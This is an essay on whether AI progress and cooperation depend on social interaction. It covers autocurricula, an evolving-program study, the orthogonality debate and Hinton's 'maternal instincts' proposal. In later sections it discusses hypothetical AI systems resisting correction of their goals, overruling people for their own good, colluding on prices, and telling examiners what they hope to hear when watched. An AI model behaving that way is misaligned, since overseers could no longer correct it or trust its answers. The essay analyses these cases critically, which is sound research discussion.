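Copies of one AI model make the same mistakes largely because they learned from the same data. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, expect data to become the main limit on AI progress. Even a model that had learned everything people have written would be limited to what that writing contains. Their example is the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics. A model trained on all human knowledge from before the experiment could not have predicted the result. To go further, AI has to generate new data, and they think interaction with other agents is the most promising source.

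An agent can also generate data alone. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards, so every attempt adds to its experience. But in a small world that never changes, the program soon settles into a routine, sees the same things and stops learning. Programmers can reward curiosity, but they still have to decide what the program should be curious about. A language model can train on its own writing, but unusual material becomes rarer with each round.

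### Autocurricula

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a one-player game on a 19-by-19 grid. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, where 72 stones enclose 289 points, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player joins with white stones and the players can capture each other's stones, the game becomes roughly Go, which people have studied for more than two thousand years.

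A sequence of challenges that arises naturally in this way is called an autocurriculum. Nobody has to design the lessons, because each player's improvement sets a new problem for the other. AlphaZero's self-play works this way. An autocurriculum also keeps the problems at a suitable level. A beginner who played only grandmasters would never win, and so would never find out which moves were better than others, whereas some moves succeed against another beginner.

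Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues look for similar processes in three forms of social life:

- **Living close together.** Animals that don't know one another still compete. Crowding pushes some of them to look for food elsewhere, and cheetahs and their prey make each other faster.
- **Social relationships.** When animals recognise one another, they can copy successful neighbours, form alliances and cheat, which leads to the Machiavellian arms race.
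- **Major evolutionary transitions.** Separate units merge into a larger one, as single cells did when they formed bodies. The larger unit then shapes what its members experience, so that they specialise and work together.

Competition, imitation and merging into a larger unit can each stop producing anything new. In two-player zero-sum games, highly skilled players end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Copying can be easier than inventing, so a population may fill up with imitators who have less and less worth copying. Individuals that merge into a larger unit tend to become simpler. Some social insects, for example, have specialised castes with smaller brains.

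Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want AI to follow one exception, human culture. People pass on discoveries through language and move between overlapping groups without becoming mere parts of one organism. The result is what the researchers call compounding innovation, in which each discovery creates opportunities for more. They admit that current multi-agent systems "still fail at compounding innovation". Since each process has had only partial success alone, they propose combining them. This is a reasonable research plan, but the only evidence that the combination works comes from one species, humans.

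### Learning from problems with checkable answers

Progress since 2023 supports only half of this forecast. Developers did turn to training models on their own attempts, but much of this training uses an automatic check instead of another agent. In the Countdown experiment, for example, the reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format. In 14 months, AI systems went from solving almost none of the hardest FrontierMath problems to solving almost all of them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that progress came from training on checkable problems rather than from larger models or more computing time, but agents that learn from one another don't seem to have been necessary for most of it.

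This doesn't contradict the warning about reinforcement learning, which applied to small, unchanging worlds. Mathematics doesn't change, but it is so large that a solver can keep finding new problems for a very long time. Progress may depend on how rich the source of problems is, whether or not it contains other agents. The double-slit example fits this explanation better than the social one. A hundred agents debating in a sealed room could have predicted the result no better than one agent could, but a single agent with a lamp and two slits could have observed it.

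Other agents are likely to matter more where no program can check the answer, such as in predicting whether a treaty will hold or a joke will offend. People have also chosen most of the problems that AI has solved, and for innovation to compound, someone has to work out which questions are worth asking next.

### Programs that evolve not to steal

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world that combines several of these social pressures. It contains 16,384 programs, each starting as 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and meets a partner. Each operation uses one unit, and the program with more energy is more likely to act next. A program reproduces by overwriting its partner's code with its own. Programs that can do this arise by chance and spread.

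The programs can also steal energy. A program keeps 80% of what it steals, and the rest disappears. Suppose a program uses 11 units of energy to copy itself and steals 10 units each time. The table shows how much energy a program gains from one meeting.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program doesn't steal** | 13 | 3 |
| **Program steals** | 21 | 11 |

A program gains more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is hard to sustain in such a dilemma when agents meet at random and can't remember past encounters, yet stealing stayed rare in the main experiments. Jha and colleagues attribute this to thieves wasting energy they need to copy themselves. Programs that don't steal build up reserves and act faster, and one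 of them overwrote a thief before the thief could finish.

The waste alone doesn't explain the result. When the researchers varied the share that a thief kept from 25% to 95%, thieves made up between 17% and 21% of the population, with no clear trend. A simpler model suggests that the timing of reproduction also matters. Thieves took over if the energy they had just stolen affected who reproduced, while cooperators took over if reproduction depended instead on the energy each had before the meeting.

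In another version, programs could gain energy by doing sums. A program could add its partner's number to its own, which gave both of them energy, or add a fixed number, which gave energy only to itself. The selfish sum gave a program more energy whatever its partner did, but the joint sum became more common, and did so more reliably when programs interacted only with their neighbours. When some places received more energy than others, populations that mixed at random, unlike those limited to neighbours, collapsed into simpler programs with little energy.

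Adding two numbers falls far short of compounding innovation. The cooperation is also limited, since even a program that never steals reproduces by erasing its partner's code. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their programs can freely read and rewrite one another, which many real systems can't. But the experiment shows that cooperative behaviour can evolve without perspective taking, since nothing in the set-up requires a program to work out what its partner knows or wants.

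### Booking a table in 2027

The way an AI system learns may affect how it behaves among people as well as how capable it becomes. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, accept that a system trained without regard to others' responses could be an extremely capable problem solver. They doubt that it would cooperate. (This isn't an independent second opinion. Joel Leibo co-wrote this paper and both of the earlier ones on autocurricula, and Natasha Jaques also worked on the Z80 study.)

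They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI booking systems have learned to make phantom bookings to get their own users as many tables as possible. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, while pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand. Although each system has done exactly what its designers asked, fully booked restaurants have empty tables, prices surge for tables that don't exist, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

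Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on a good equilibrium rather than a bad one. This can include competition if it leads to a good result. In San Francisco, honest booking might be one stable arrangement and phantom booking another.

They trace such failures to three assumptions that AI developers rarely state. The first, exogeneity, is that the world works the same way whatever the system does. The second, stationarity, is that conditions after release will match the training and test data. The third, singleton framing, is that only the system makes strategic choices, so people and other machines are just patterns to predict and exploit.

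All three fit the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent that makes a series of choices. The agent tries to maximise:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\right]$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state.
- $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, which depends on the state of the world and on the agent's action.
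- $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows $\pi$.

A fixed rule, $P(s'|s,a)$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $P$ includes the effects of other people's behaviour but doesn't represent that behaviour separately. If restaurants honoured 95% of bookings last year, $P$ contains that figure as though it were a law of nature.

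In a Markov game, each of $n$ agents has its own policy and its own reward:

$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0}+\gamma r_{i,1}+\gamma^{2}r_{i,2}+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at time $t$, which now depends on what every agent does. Agent $i$'s expected return, $J_i$, therefore depends on everyone's policies. In general, no policy is best regardless of what the others do, so researchers look for equilibria instead. There may be several, as when drivers could all keep to the left or all keep to the right, and some may be much worse than others.

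Trivedi and colleagues define the gap between training and deployment as:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

The first term is how well the policy does on data from before its release, and the second is how well it does after others have responded to it. Suppose a booking system finds a suitable table for 60% of its users, and in old data each phantom booking per user adds 10 percentage points. With three phantom bookings per user, the system scores 90% in training. After release, restaurants respond by overbooking, and each phantom booking now subtracts 15 points as well as adding 10. The real score is 60 + 30 − 45 = 45%, so the gap is 45 points. A fourth phantom booking per user would raise the training score to 100% and lower the real score to 40%.

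Trivedi and colleagues call this property self-undermining. They prove that it occurs if other agents' responses harm the system more than it gains directly. This is true almost by definition, and the harder question is how often real agents respond this way. Other agents' responses can also help the system. Drivers who learn that a self-driving car always keeps left can keep left too, and the car then does better on the road than expected from its training.

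The paper's evidence includes cases where a system did well but harmed other people. Pricing algorithms in simulated markets have learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level. This is bad for customers, but the algorithms are succeeding at what their designers asked. They also learned alongside one another, so training among others doesn't guarantee good behaviour towards everyone else.

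### Predicting the response to oneself

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the objection that a capable enough solver might simply predict how everyone would respond to it and plan accordingly. First, no past data can show what happens when a new kind of system operates at large scale among people who know about it. Second, people respond to predictions about themselves, which can make the predictions wrong. Third, there are too many combinations of people, institutions and algorithms to model them all. They point to financial markets, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders act on any pattern they find and so remove it.

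However, a prediction can still be right after people respond to it. Suppose some voters favour the underdog, so a candidate's share of the vote will be 66% minus a fifth of the share a pollster announces. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 54%, but a pollster who allows for the effect can announce 55% and be right. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions.

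*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this idea to agents that predict one another. AIXI, an ideal agent, treats itself as separate from its environment. The paper adapts it so that agents also predict their own actions. Because these agents reason about themselves as part of the world, they can also reason about others that run similar algorithms. In theory, their predictions of one another can be consistent however many levels deep the reasoning goes. The agents are idealised, and people don't run algorithms like theirs, so the result is more a proof of possibility than a plan for building such agents.

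Markets are also a poor guide to contests between unequal minds, since traders compete with others who are about as clever and have similar information. A chess master can predict a child's next moves quite well, because the child doesn't reason deeply about the master's plans. A superintelligence might be able to predict individual people in the same way. It would have more trouble predicting other AI systems of similar ability, or a whole society that was trying to surprise it.

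Trivedi and colleagues also answer that good prediction would not make it legitimate for one system to decide for everyone. People disagree about values, and an open society lets them challenge important decisions. If they see an arrangement as illegitimate, they may resist it or withdraw. This is a good reason not to hand decisions to such a system, but a weaker reason to think the system couldn't impose them, because a machine that could predict resistance might also be able to prevent it.

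Better prediction wouldn't solve the booking problem either. Suppose all three booking systems foresee the empty tables. If one of them stops making phantom bookings, its users may lose tables to the other two, and the restaurants may still be overbooked. Each system could therefore understand the problem perfectly and still contribute to it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Requiring a deposit for every booking might quickly fix the problem without making any of the systems smarter. This supports the view of Trivedi and colleagues that cooperation needs institutions as well as capable agents, but it also means their example doesn't depend on the systems having been trained alone.

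Some researchers propose testing AI systems among agents that adapt to them, but admit that no current method meets all their requirements. They also cite research in which language models retaliated without forgiveness in repeated games and failed to coordinate. They argue that if greater scale were enough, such failures should shrink as models improve. One set of results from older models can't show whether the failures have shrunk.

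### The orthogonality thesis

A system can predict people well without caring what happens to them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at finding ways to reach goals, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A kidnapper and a police negotiator both need to know what a frightened family will do next, but they use that knowledge for different ends. On this view, a superintelligence could understand people better than any negotiator and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

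Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Even if he is right, we can't infer from this which goals an AI system will have after training. His claim is compatible with training usually producing either kind systems or indifferent ones.

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) criticizes an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise, but only skill at reaching a given goal in the second. General intelligence, in their view, includes the ability to step back from a task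 and reconsider its purpose. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

They imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it realises that it could win by bribing its opponent and that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why it would never also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid hurting people. If the program can think about bank robbery and its own survival, it seems arbitrary to say that it wouldn't think about ethics too.

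Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider these thoughts without accepting them. Suppose a machine whose only goal is more paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the old one. He allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the machine unless it changes its goal, and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then agree to care about ecosystems because that would lead to more paperclips.

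Häggström concedes that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that the machine has a stable final goal to begin with. His argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel bound to act on. Philosophers dispute whether such truths exist, whether intelligence is enough to find them and whether knowing them is enough to motivate anyone. Müller and Cannon's hope depends on all three being true, or something close to that. Häggström is sceptical but thinks nobody can rule it out.

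His reply is convincing for a machine with one fixed goal, but less so for a system that has picked up a mixture of loosely defined goals in training, because reflection might change how it balances them, as it does in people. That change could also be for the worse, for example if a system that had learned to be kind reasoned that it should stop.

The adult in the chess example needs more than perspective taking. To let the child win for the right reason, the adult has to see that losing would upset the child and also care about that.

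### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, thinks developers will have to build this concern into AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested giving AI "maternal instincts", because the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 he was still arguing that people need AI mothers instead of AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

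The biology partly supports him. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how birth and breastfeeding in mammals release oxytocin, a hormone that helps mothers bond with their young and respond to them. They describe friendship and pair bonds as extensions of the same system. Mammals therefore care about one another because they evolved a tendency to form attachments, not simply because they understand one another well. They use whatever understanding they have to serve those attachments.

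Hinton also expects most AI mothers to keep the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is Häggström's argument about paperclips applied to a better goal. An agent that cares about people will judge any proposed change to itself partly by how it would affect them. But the same stability would preserve a mistake in the goal. If developers built a machine that cared about people's safety but not their freedom, it would have reason to resist correction and to overrule people for their own good, as mothers do with their children. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, one of Hinton's slides described AI that wants humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". Adults might not want a machine to decide what their potential is.

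Hinton has said he doesn't know how to create such instincts technically, according to Entrepreneur. Developers would also have trouble telling whether they had succeeded. A machine that was very good at perspective taking could predict the caring answer its examiners hoped to hear, and give it whether or not it cared. Developers would need evidence from the model's internal workings, or from situations where it didn't detect that anyone was watching and where caring put it at a disadvantage.
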